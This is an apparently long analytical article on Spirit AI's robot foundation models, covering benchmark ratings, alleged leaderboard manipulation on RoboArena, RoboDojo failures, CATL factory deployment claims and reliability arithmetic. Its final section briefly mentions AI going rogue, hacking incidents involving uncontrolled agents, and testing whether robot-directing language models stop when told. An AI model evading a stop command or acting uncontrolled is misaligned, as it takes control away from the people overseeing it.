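$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nu_t\,\sigma(\theta_A+\psi_{A,t}-\tau_t)\,\bigl[1-\sigma(\theta_B+\psi_{B,t}-\tau_t)\bigr]$$

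Here $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley-Terry formula, $\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, $\tau_t$ is the group's difficulty, and $\psi$ allows for a model being unusually good or bad at that kind of task. The product is roughly the chance that A succeeds at the task and B fails. Suppose A succeeds at 80% of the tasks in a group and B at 60%. A wins outright with probability 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and B with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. In an easier group, with success rates of 99% and 98%, these probabilities fall to about 0.02 and 0.01, so most comparisons there give little information about which model is better. In the paper's tests, this version ranked models more accurately than Elo or Bradley-Terry did.

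In early June 2026, Spirit v1.6 had a RoboArena rating of 1,924, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had 1,881, and another NVIDIA project, DreamZero, had 1,763. NVIDIA calls these ratings Elo scores. If they use the usual Elo scale, Spirit v1.6 should win about 56% of comparisons with Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which it leads by 43 points, and about 72% of comparisons with DreamZero.

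This kind of rating doesn't measure how often a robot completes its task, because a model can win 72% of its comparisons by failing slightly less badly than the other model.

The Next Web gave neither a margin of error nor the number of comparisons. Even with a complete set of 100 comparisons against similarly strong opponents whose ratings are already known, the margin of error would be about 70 points in either direction, so a 43-point lead would leave first place in doubt. A lead of that size implies a win rate of about 56%, and distinguishing that from 50% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 250 direct comparisons.

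### The withdrawn first place

Spirit AI announced its RoboArena result on 3 June, the same day as its 1.5-billion-yuan funding round. About a week and a half later, Karl Pertsch, one of the benchmark's leaders, wrote that the organisers had found signs of manipulation. In *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, a statement reposted on 15 June, Pertsch (2026) said that the evidence had appeared over several weeks, that members of the robotics community had flagged some of it, and that the organisers had taken steps to protect the benchmark.

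钛媒体 linked the investigation to Spirit v1.6. It reported that RoboArena said on 14 June that only 25 of the model's comparisons were still valid after the organisers rolled back the rest. The ranking requires 100, so they removed the entry. Spirit AI had not responded by 3 July, when the article came out. 钛媒体 also wrote that the removal came 72 hours after the model's triumph, but the removal date it gives is 11 days after Spirit AI's announcement.

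Accounts differ on whether the entry disappeared. A June blog post, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, describes Spirit's model as still competing for first place, but with a new warning that it had few samples. RoboArena may have added the warning and later removed the model, or moved the model out of the official ranking without deleting it. Either way, Spirit v1.6 no longer had a valid first place. Of the three leading scores reported in June, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy's was the highest remaining.

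According to the same post, RoboArena depends on teams that volunteer to compare other people's models, and the abuse involved some teams often leaving their assigned comparisons unfinished. This can bias a ranking without anyone entering a false result. Suppose a team recognises its own model, which wins half of its comparisons, and abandons half of the comparisons the model is losing. Out of 100 comparisons, the server would receive 50 wins and 25 losses. The recorded win rate would rise from 50% to 67%, which is worth about 120 rating points, nearly three times Spirit v1.6's lead.

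Teams might recognise their own models despite the blinding. In the 2025 design, each developer hosted its model on its own server, and evaluators received the servers' internet addresses, not the models' names. A team that both submitted a model and evaluated others could therefore recognise its own address. Teams had an incentive to do both, because each comparison they ran earned them a credit for a test of their own model. Atreya and colleagues warned in their paper that they had not tested the system against evaluators who tried to distort it.

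This does not establish that Spirit AI cheated, because 钛媒体 did not report who ran the rejected comparisons or whether they favoured the model. With only 25 comparisons, the margin of error is around 140 rating points, which is too large to tell whether v1.6 was a good model or a poor one. The company could have answered much of the criticism by publishing its account of the rejected comparisons and asking for new comparisons.

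An independent check was hard to find. NVIDIA says the rankings from RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. NVIDIA's staff run the tests, which makes them harder for entrants to manipulate, but Spirit's model was not among those tested, according to the June post.

### One success in 180 attempts

The most damaging results for Spirit v1.5 come from RoboDojo, a benchmark introduced in July (Chen, Chen and colleagues, *RoboDojo*, 2026). The team comes mostly from universities in China, Hong Kong and the United States, and a non-profit foundation maintains the ranking without commercial sponsorship. RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. Some of the simulated tasks test abilities that few current models have, such as remembering an object after a conveyor belt has carried it out of sight.

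The real tasks use three kinds of two-armed robot and, like Table30, ten attempts per task. Chen, Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *XPolicyLab*, published the standings as of 4 August:

| Place | Model | Score | Success rate | Successes in 180 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | π0.5 | 22.9 | 12.8% | 23 |
| 2 | InternVLA-A1 | 12.0 | 7.2% | 13 |
| 3 | G0 | 9.0 | 4.4% | 8 |
| 7 | π0 | 5.8 | 1.7% | 3 |
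| 9 | Spirit v1.5 | 1.6 | 0.6% | 1 |
| 10 | Dexbotic-DM0 | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0 |

(The last column is calculated from the success rates.) The tasks were hard for every model, and the difference between one success and three could easily be luck. π0.5's lead over Spirit v1.5 is unlikely to be luck, because it is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5. Spirit v1.5 had 23 more successes than π0.5 in January, but 22 fewer in August, when there were fewer attempts.

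A good model may fail at every task if it is badly integrated, for example if the software gives it images with the colours in the wrong order. XPolicyLab is a set of common software connections designed to prevent such mistakes, and its contributor list credits Junliang Guo and two others with the Spirit v1.5 connection. He is almost certainly the Guo Junliang who now leads Spirit AI's work on models, so the company was probably involved, which makes a simple integration error less likely. Poor fine-tuning for RoboDojo's robots remains a plausible explanation, particularly as Spirit AI's instructions for fine-tuning v1.5 were overdue in April.

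*A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at how the models failed. Its method, PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, uses an AI model to estimate from video how much of the task the robot has completed at each moment. The paper applies this method to RoboDojo recordings of nine models, using the ranking as of 3 July.

| Measure on real robots | Spirit v1.5 | π0.5 | Spirit v1.5's place among nine |
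|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts reaching 25% of the task | 66.7% | 85.3% | 3rd |
| Attempts reaching 50% | 29.2% | 60.6% | 6th |
| Attempts reaching 75% | 7.5% | 38.8% | 8th |
| Attempts completed | 0% | 17.1% | 9th |
| Share of the largest setback later recovered | 50.8% | 100% | 9th |

Spirit v1.5 was fairly good at starting tasks but very bad at finishing them. A robot would get similar scores if it reliably reached for the right mug but couldn't hang it on a hook.

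The last row matters most for Spirit AI's theory of data. The company has argued that unscripted recordings are valuable partly because they show how people recover when something goes wrong. But when v1.5 lost progress on these robots, it recovered less of it than any other model. In simulation, it ranked 12th of 16 on the same measure and last overall.

That counts against the theory, but only weakly, because an AI judge made the measurements and the comparison may not be like for like. Spirit v1.5's percentages are consistent with 120 videos and π0.5's with 170, so v1.5 may have faced fewer of the tasks. The results also aren't independent of the August standings, because both come from RoboDojo. However, π0.5's figures imply 29 successes in the July recordings and 23 in August, so the organisers probably repeated or rescored some attempts in between.

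### Newer models and newer tests

Models are overtaken quickly on these rankings, so Spirit AI's first place in January is a poor guide to how it compared with its rivals at the end of the year. By August, two Chinese models had overtaken π0.5 by a wide margin in RoboDojo's simulated tasks. Galaxea's G0.5 scored 20.23 and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* 20.07, while π0.5 was fifth with 11.41. Spirit v1.5 was not in the top ten.

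Xiaomi's result is encouraging for the broader idea that Spirit AI is pursuing, because Xiaomi pre-trained its model on handheld-gripper recordings. But neither of the two leaders was in the August top ten for real robots, which π0.5 still led. Liu and colleagues compared the simulation and real-robot rankings of nine models and found only a weak correlation, from 0.18 to 0.58 depending on the measure. Simulation results were especially poor predictors of real-robot performance on tasks that need precise alignment, such as inserting tubes.

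The competition has also widened beyond VLA models. In October, 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) reported on tests in which general-purpose models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini directed robots. A separate benchmark with a similar name, *RoboColosseum* (2026), compares five VLA models with three general AI agents on four kinds of robot, including a Unitree G1 humanoid. One track tests models without task-specific training, and the other tests them after controlled fine-tuning. The fine-tuning track should reduce the problem with the January comparison on RoboChallenge, where one team tuned its own model and someone else tuned the rival's.

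### From a rank back to the training data

These benchmarks measure whole systems, so a result depends on the pre-training data, the network, the fine-tuning, the software that sends commands to the robot and the skill of the people who put it all together. Nearly all the tasks are short jobs at a table, often done with one arm and a simple gripper. They are a reasonable test of whether a model can pick up the right object and put it in the right place, but not of whether it can work an eight-hour shift. They are also unlikely to show any advantage from training on recordings of human fingers.

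A model's high rank does not show why it did well. Spirit AI presented Spirit v1.5, its winning January model, under a title calling clean data the enemy, while the June blog post attributes part of π0.5's long stay near the top to tens of thousands of hours of high-quality robot data. Both explanations are plausible, but the rankings are not enough to choose between them because the two models differ in much more than their data. Spirit v1.5 also succeeded only once in 180 attempts on RoboDojo, which has to count against dirty data if its first place counts in favour.

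Spirit AI is well placed to run a better test. It could fine-tune the two models from its January comparison of scripted and unscripted data in the same way and enter both on Table30. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 7.7 points, it would need about 660 attempts with each model, or slightly more than two full runs of the benchmark. A similar comparison between a model pre-trained on human recordings and one pre-trained on robot recordings would test the claim that matters more for the company's costs.

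## Robots at work in factories and shops

Factory work is in one respect a harder test than a benchmark, because the robot has to do the same job correctly all day. Spirit AI's main example is the battery maker CATL, which began using Moz1 robots in December 2025 at its Zhongzhou base in Luoyang, central China. The robot, which CATL calls Xiao Mo, plugs in the cables for the last electrical tests before a battery pack leaves the production line.

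### Plugging in a battery pack

CATL's announcement, as relayed in ChinaEVHome's *Embodied AI Robots Achieve Scaled Deployment at CATL's Battery Production Lines* (2025), and All About Industries' *Humanoid Robots in Battery Production at CATL* describe the main parts of the job. It goes roughly like this:

1. A battery pack arrives at the test station. The line handles many models in small batches, so the position of the pack and its sockets varies.
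2. The robot's VLA model uses camera images to find the socket and adjusts the arm's posture.
3. The robot pushes in a test plug on a flexible cable. It adjusts the force so that the plug connects firmly without damaging anything.
4. The robot checks the connection and reports any problem.
5. The test equipment measures the pack, and the robot unplugs the cable.

People used to do this by hand. A good reason to use a robot is that the plugs carry hundreds of volts, so a bad connection can cause an electric arc.

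An industrial arm with programmed movements does badly here because a cable bends differently each time. The cable can twist the plug in the gripper or catch on the edge of the pack, so the arm may reach the right position with the plug pointing the wrong way. For a single product, an engineer can build a rigid holder that keeps the plug straight. But with many battery models in small batches, each model may need its own holder and program, and paying a person can be cheaper.

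### Who measured the 99%

CATL said the robot connected the plugs successfully more than 99% of the time and worked at the pace of a skilled worker. In *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant*, Tang also reported CATL's claim that the robot handles three times the daily workload of manual operation. The claims about pace and daily workload are compatible if the robot works three shifts a day and a person works one.

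Spirit AI repeated the 99% figure in its February press release, and Han gave it to 证券时报 in July. These are probably all the same measurement. None of the accounts includes the number of attempts, the period they cover or the definition of a success. Success could mean that the plug went in on the first push, that it went in eventually, or that nobody had to help. If a robot inserts 90% of plugs on the first push and 90% of the rest on the second, its success rate is 90% by the first definition and 99% by the second.

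A newer figure appeared in July in 北京日报's *京企破解机器人“大脑”关键难题* (2026), a report on a press visit to Spirit AI. It credits Moz1 with handling nearly 1,000 batteries at CATL without a fault, at a pace faster than a skilled worker's. If the success rate were exactly 99% and each battery needed only one connection, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about 1 in 23,000. Either the true rate is much higher than 99%, or a failed push that the robot corrects doesn't count as a fault. A success rate of about 99.93% would give an even chance of 1,000 in a row.

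A thousand batteries is also a small number for a factory. Over the seven months from December to July, it would average fewer than five a day, which sounds more like a trial than regular production. The article gives no dates for the figure, so it may cover a shorter period.

CATL has reasons to present these robots favorably. Its vice-chairman, Li Ping, founded Borui Capital, an early investor in Spirit AI, and Caixin's *CATL Tests Humanoid Robots on Battery Production Lines* (2025) calls Spirit AI an "affiliated startup". The robot also runs on CATL's batteries, so reports of its success promote CATL's own product. However, CATL bears the cost if a robot damages a battery pack or stops the line, so its continued use of the robots is better evidence of how well they work than its announcement. Caixin reported that humanoid demonstrations in factories typically last less than a month, while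 Reuters still listed Spirit AI's robots at CATL nine months after the launch.

The reported deployment is small. In September 2026, Reuters put the number of Moz1 robots at CATL and JD.com together in the "tens", in an article carried by AsiaOne. A report from Hangzhou on 30 September and Han's interview with 金融界 in November named the same customers but gave no newer count. CATL called its line the world's first battery-pack line to use humanoid robots at scale, according to Monika in *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*, while Caixin said CATL had begun testing them.

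Even a perfect record at CATL would be weak evidence that training on human data works. Neither CATL's announcement nor Spirit AI's press release gives the amount of data from the line used for fine-tuning. A robot might learn one plugging job well from enough teleoperated recordings, without any human video. The robot at CATL also lacks complex, human-like hands, according to Caixin's AI-generated digest of its article, so the job is a poor test of learning from recordings of human fingers.

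### Another robot at the same customer

Spirit AI's account conflicts with that of a rival, Galbot. 投中网's *宁王严选，银河通用* (2026), a very promotional article from June, describes Galbot as the only embodied AI company to have passed CATL's acceptance procedure and the only one whose robots routinely work on CATL's production lines. It reports that Galbot passed in March and has nearly 100 robots there.

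If that is right, Spirit AI's robots had not passed by June, six months after CATL announced that they had taken over the final tests. Both accounts could be true if the robots were doing real work while on trial. But CATL has a conflict of interest here too, since 投中网 reports that CATL invested 1.1 billion yuan in Galbot in June 2025. National Business Daily described Galbot's work at CATL as a pilot in a June 2026 article republished by Huxiu.

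The two robots also do different jobs. Galbot's S1 moves and picks materials and can carry up to 50 kilograms with its two arms, according to 福建日报's *首款搭载宁德时代电池的重载人形机器人投用* (2026). Spirit AI's robot plugs in flexible cables, which requires finer control, so Galbot's larger fleet doesn't show that Galbot has the better model. The fleet does suggest that CATL will install robots by the dozen once it is satisfied with them, and that Spirit AI can't assume it will get those orders.

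### What 99% means on a production line

If a line needs 1,000 connections a day and the robot succeeds at 99% of them, it will fail about ten times a day, usually between four and sixteen. At five minutes each, fixing the failures would take a worker about 50 minutes a day, but somebody has to stay nearby because they come at unpredictable times. A stopped line may also cost far more than the worker's time. At a 99.9% success rate, the robot would fail about once a day, and at 99.99%, about once every ten days.

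Retrying can help a lot, but a failure caused by something like a bent pin will probably happen again on the second push. If half of the ten daily failures have a cause like that, about five a day will still need a person. If the robot noticed every failure and its second push also worked 99% of the time, only about one connection every ten days would need a person.

Failures that the robot doesn't notice are more dangerous than the ones it catches. If its check misses one in twenty failures, a bad connection on a plug carrying hundreds of volts will go unreported every two days. The check's reliability therefore matters as much as the headline success rate, but CATL didn't include a figure for it in its announcement.

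### Ten steps in a living room

Longer jobs need much higher reliability at each step. Reuters reported a 90% success rate for Spirit AI's robots on simple tasks in structured living-room environments. If tidying up after dinner consists of ten steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of finishing the whole job is

$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

so the robot would fail about two times in three. To finish 90% of the time without correcting any mistakes, it would need to succeed at each step about 99% of the time.

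Now suppose it can try each failed step once more. If $p$ is the chance that the first attempt works, $d$ the chance that the robot notices a failure and can still fix it, and $r$ the chance that the second attempt works, the chance of finishing is

$$P = \bigl[p + (1-p)\,d\,r\bigr]^{10}$$

With $p$ and $r$ both at 90%, the result depends heavily on $d$:

| Failures the robot notices and can fix | Success per step | Chance of finishing ten steps |
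|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% |
| Half | 94.5% | 57% |
| All | 99% | 90% |

Some failures, such as a smashed glass, can't be undone, so $d$ will be below 100% even if the robot notices every failure. Failures also tend to cluster. If bad lighting makes every step harder, the robot may finish almost no jobs on a badly lit day and nearly all of them on other days.

This arithmetic is the best argument for teaching robots to recover, which is part of Spirit AI's case for dirty data. The evidence that its robots recover is mixed. Spirit v1.5 ranked last of nine models at recovering lost progress on RoboDojo's real robots. In the July living-room demonstration of the newer Spirit v1.6, visitors kept reaching in and moving objects, and 北京日报 reported that the robot adjusted without stalling. But a moved object is usually easy to see in the next camera image, while a plug two millimetres short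 of its socket's end may be much harder to detect.

### Coffee, shelves and Bosch

JD.com has the other known Moz1 robots. In March 2026, one began making coffee for customers at a JD MALL, one of JD.com's physical stores. 杭州网's *从“机器人会干活”到进厂上岗，这家企业加速跑进制造业* (2026) described the retail work as validation on real robots, which suggests it was still a test in September.

JD.com also uses robots from Spirit AI's competitors. In June, IT之家's *京东MALL首批实习机器人员工上岗* (2026) described JD MALL's new robot staff, which greeted customers, guided them around and stocked shelves. The robots came from AgiBot, Unitree, Realman and others, and the article didn't mention Spirit AI. The shelf-stocking robots used a model called JoyAI-RA and placed single items successfully more than 90% of the time.

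JD.com may become a competitor in data collection. It plans to involve more than 100,000 of its own employees and up to 500,000 other people in recording work in homes, factories, shops and elsewhere, according to IT之家. Spirit AI has about 1,000 contractors. If JD.com comes near its target, it could have far more human data than Spirit AI does. So JD.com's investment in Spirit AI doesn't guarantee that it will stay a customer.

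Spirit AI may not have deployed any robots at Bosch. 杭州网 reported that the company had partnerships with Bosch China and the parts maker Schaeffler, and that its industrial partnerships covered data collection, model training, core components and robot applications. The report didn't give a number of robots or describe a specific job at either company.

The newer Moz2 was at an even earlier stage when Spirit AI showed it in July. The company plans to use it to stock supermarket shelves, make hotel deliveries, inspect buildings and guide visitors, but Gasgoo reported that for now the company would use it to test how people interact with the robot. Han told 证券时报 that people must first be willing to deal with a service robot, and that precision comes later. He plans to move skills gradually from Moz1 to Moz2. A grip that works for Moz1 may not suit Moz2's three-fingered hands, so the skills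 won't transfer automatically.

Spirit AI also won the office event and came second in the catering event at the second World Humanoid Robot Games. The office event involved setting out items for a meeting, printing documents and dealing with discarded ones. According to 杭州网, the robot worked fully autonomously. Completing a series of office chores is closer to useful work than stacking bowls, but a customer would need to know how often the robot could repeat it outside a competition.

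### The sceptics' case and Han's reply

One argument against Spirit AI's commercial prospects is its lack of large repeat orders. Another applies across the industry. According to National Business Daily's June article, a model that succeeds 95% of the time under controlled conditions often does worse on a real production line, where lighting changes, materials deform and equipment wears out.

On the line with 1,000 connections a day, a fall in the success rate from 99% to 95% would raise failures from 10 to 50 a day. Fixing all 50 at five minutes each would take more than four hours, about half of a worker's shift. A customer might reasonably buy a robot with a 99% success rate and reject one with a 95% rate, even though the difference looks small on a leaderboard.

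Robots are harder to justify financially in shops and homes than in factories. The same article said that they remained expensive there and took a long time to pay for themselves. Tian Feng, the head of a Chinese research institute, told the newspaper that the leading companies would have to move from continuous fundraising to continuous delivery in 2026 and 2027. Spirit AI had raised several billion yuan by September and had tens of robots working for its two best-known customers.

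Han's interview with 金融界 in November is the closest thing to a reply. He argued that people judge robots too crudely by looking only at whether they finish a task. In his example, two robots try to make scrambled eggs with tomatoes. One can only chop, while the other can chop, beat the eggs and toss the pan but can't light the stove. Both get zero because neither produces a cooked dish, although the second is much more capable.

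This is a fair point about measuring research progress, and several benchmarks give partial credit for that reason. But it is a weak reply to a customer, because a restaurant can't serve raw eggs. Han expects the gaps between companies to become clear in one or two years, when evaluation shifts to task completion rates. He seems to accept that finished work is the right test for the industry, but thinks it is too early to apply it.

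He also argued that general-purpose models will overtake specialised ones. He compared robots to translation software, where developers once collected pairs of translated sentences but now get better results by adapting a general language model. A company that builds a robot only for warehouses may earn money sooner, he said, but each new version of a general model will take over more of that robot's work. Spirit AI also hopes to run the same model on different makers' robots, which would spread the model's development cost over more machines.

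The translation comparison is encouraging, but robot developers don't start with an enormous store of data, as translators did with text. Han says customers' sites will help fill the gap by supplying data that improves the model, which in turn wins more customers. Tens of robots can't fill much of that gap yet, especially if many repeat the same few movements. 杭州网 still put Spirit AI's data total for the first half of the year at more than 200,000 hours, the figure the company had given in February.

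### When the company expects robots to be useful

Gao told Reuters in September 2026 that he expected robotics to reach its "GPT-3.0 milestone" by mid-2027, when robots would respond to instructions in ordinary language with reasonable actions "to attempt the task". The AsiaOne version opens with a stronger claim, that robots will be able to complete most general-purpose tasks as soon as 2027. The difference is large because a robot that attempts a ten-step job sensibly may still fail to complete it most of the time.

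Spirit AI's founder expects industrial use to begin within one to two years and robots to do simpler jobs in shops and other commercial settings in about two. Homes will take at least eight years, until 2034 or later, according to *Spirit AI founder sees robot brain breakthrough by 2027*. Sun Rongyi, a vice-president of the company, told *Beijing Daily* (北京日报) that factories come first because their jobs are valuable and clearly defined and produce good data, while shops are less predictable and involve more contact with people. The company considers homes the most complex setting, with the most varied needs.

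This caution about homes is hard to reconcile with the company's founding ambition that 10% of the world's people will own a robot within ten years. That would require roughly 800 million robots, whereas manufacturers shipped about 17,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, by 投中网's count. Gao's earliest date for homes would leave only about two years to reach the goal, even if the ten years began in 2026.

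In November, Han compared robots to self-driving cars. He said robots in 2025 could do single jobs such as folding clothes or pouring water, which he likened to level 1. In 2026, he said, they could chain jobs together to tidy a living room or sort orders, which put them close to an early form of level 2. In cars, a level 1 system helps with either steering or speed, while a level 2 system controls both under a person's constant supervision.

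A robot that needs constant supervision saves a factory little labour unless one person can watch several machines. Carmakers were already selling level 2 systems in the mid-2010s, and a decade later most cars with driver assistance still needed a supervising driver. Moving robots up another level may therefore take much longer than the year Han gives for going from level 1 to level 2.

Han also expects the "ChatGPT moment" for robots within one to two years, or by late 2028. Gao's comparison with GPT-3, taken literally, implies a later date. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT about two and a half years later, so a GPT-3 for robots in mid-2027 would put the ChatGPT moment around the end of 2029. Neither man offered a measured trend that favors either date.

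### Emergency braking and its limits

Gao told Reuters that Spirit AI's robots control force throughout the body and brake automatically when the force between the robot and its surroundings becomes too high. If an arm swinging towards a shelf hit a person's shoulder, the robot would detect the unexpected resistance and stop before pushing harder. This is a sensible basic protection, and it doesn't depend on the AI model identifying what the robot has hit.

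A force limit doesn't protect against every danger. The limit has to be higher than the force the job requires, or the robot would brake every time it pushed in a stiff plug. Some harmful actions need very little force. The robot at JD MALL handles hot coffee, and a Reuters photograph from Spirit AI's Beijing data centre shows a robot chopping a vegetable. A knife can cut a finger with less force than it takes to open a fridge. For these jobs, the robot has to recognise the danger before contact.

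Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who doubts that video can teach dexterity, is more cautious about physical safety. In the same September 2025 essay, he advised people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots because they can release a lot of energy when they fall. A force limit does little to protect someone from a heavy robot that is already falling. His warning applies less to Moz1, which has a wheeled base and doesn't need to balance on two legs. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that Spirit AI's safety approach would work for walking humanoids.

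Gao thinks the risk of an AI going rogue is less pressing for robots than for language models, because robot models are still too immature. He expects research on advanced safety and alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend) to become "much more actionable" once robots reach a "GPT-4.0" stage. He has a point, since it is hard to study whether a robot will pursue a bad plan when it still struggles with tasks like unscrewing a bottle cap.

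But a general-purpose language model, rather than the robot model, may make the plan. In tests reported in October, models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini were already directing robots. Such a system could inherit the language model's problems long before it can handle objects skilfully. Reuters noted that American AI companies had called for a slowdown after hacking incidents involving uncontrolled agents. Researchers can already test whether such a system refuses dangerous instructions or stops when told to, and it is safer to find failures while the robot is still clumsy.
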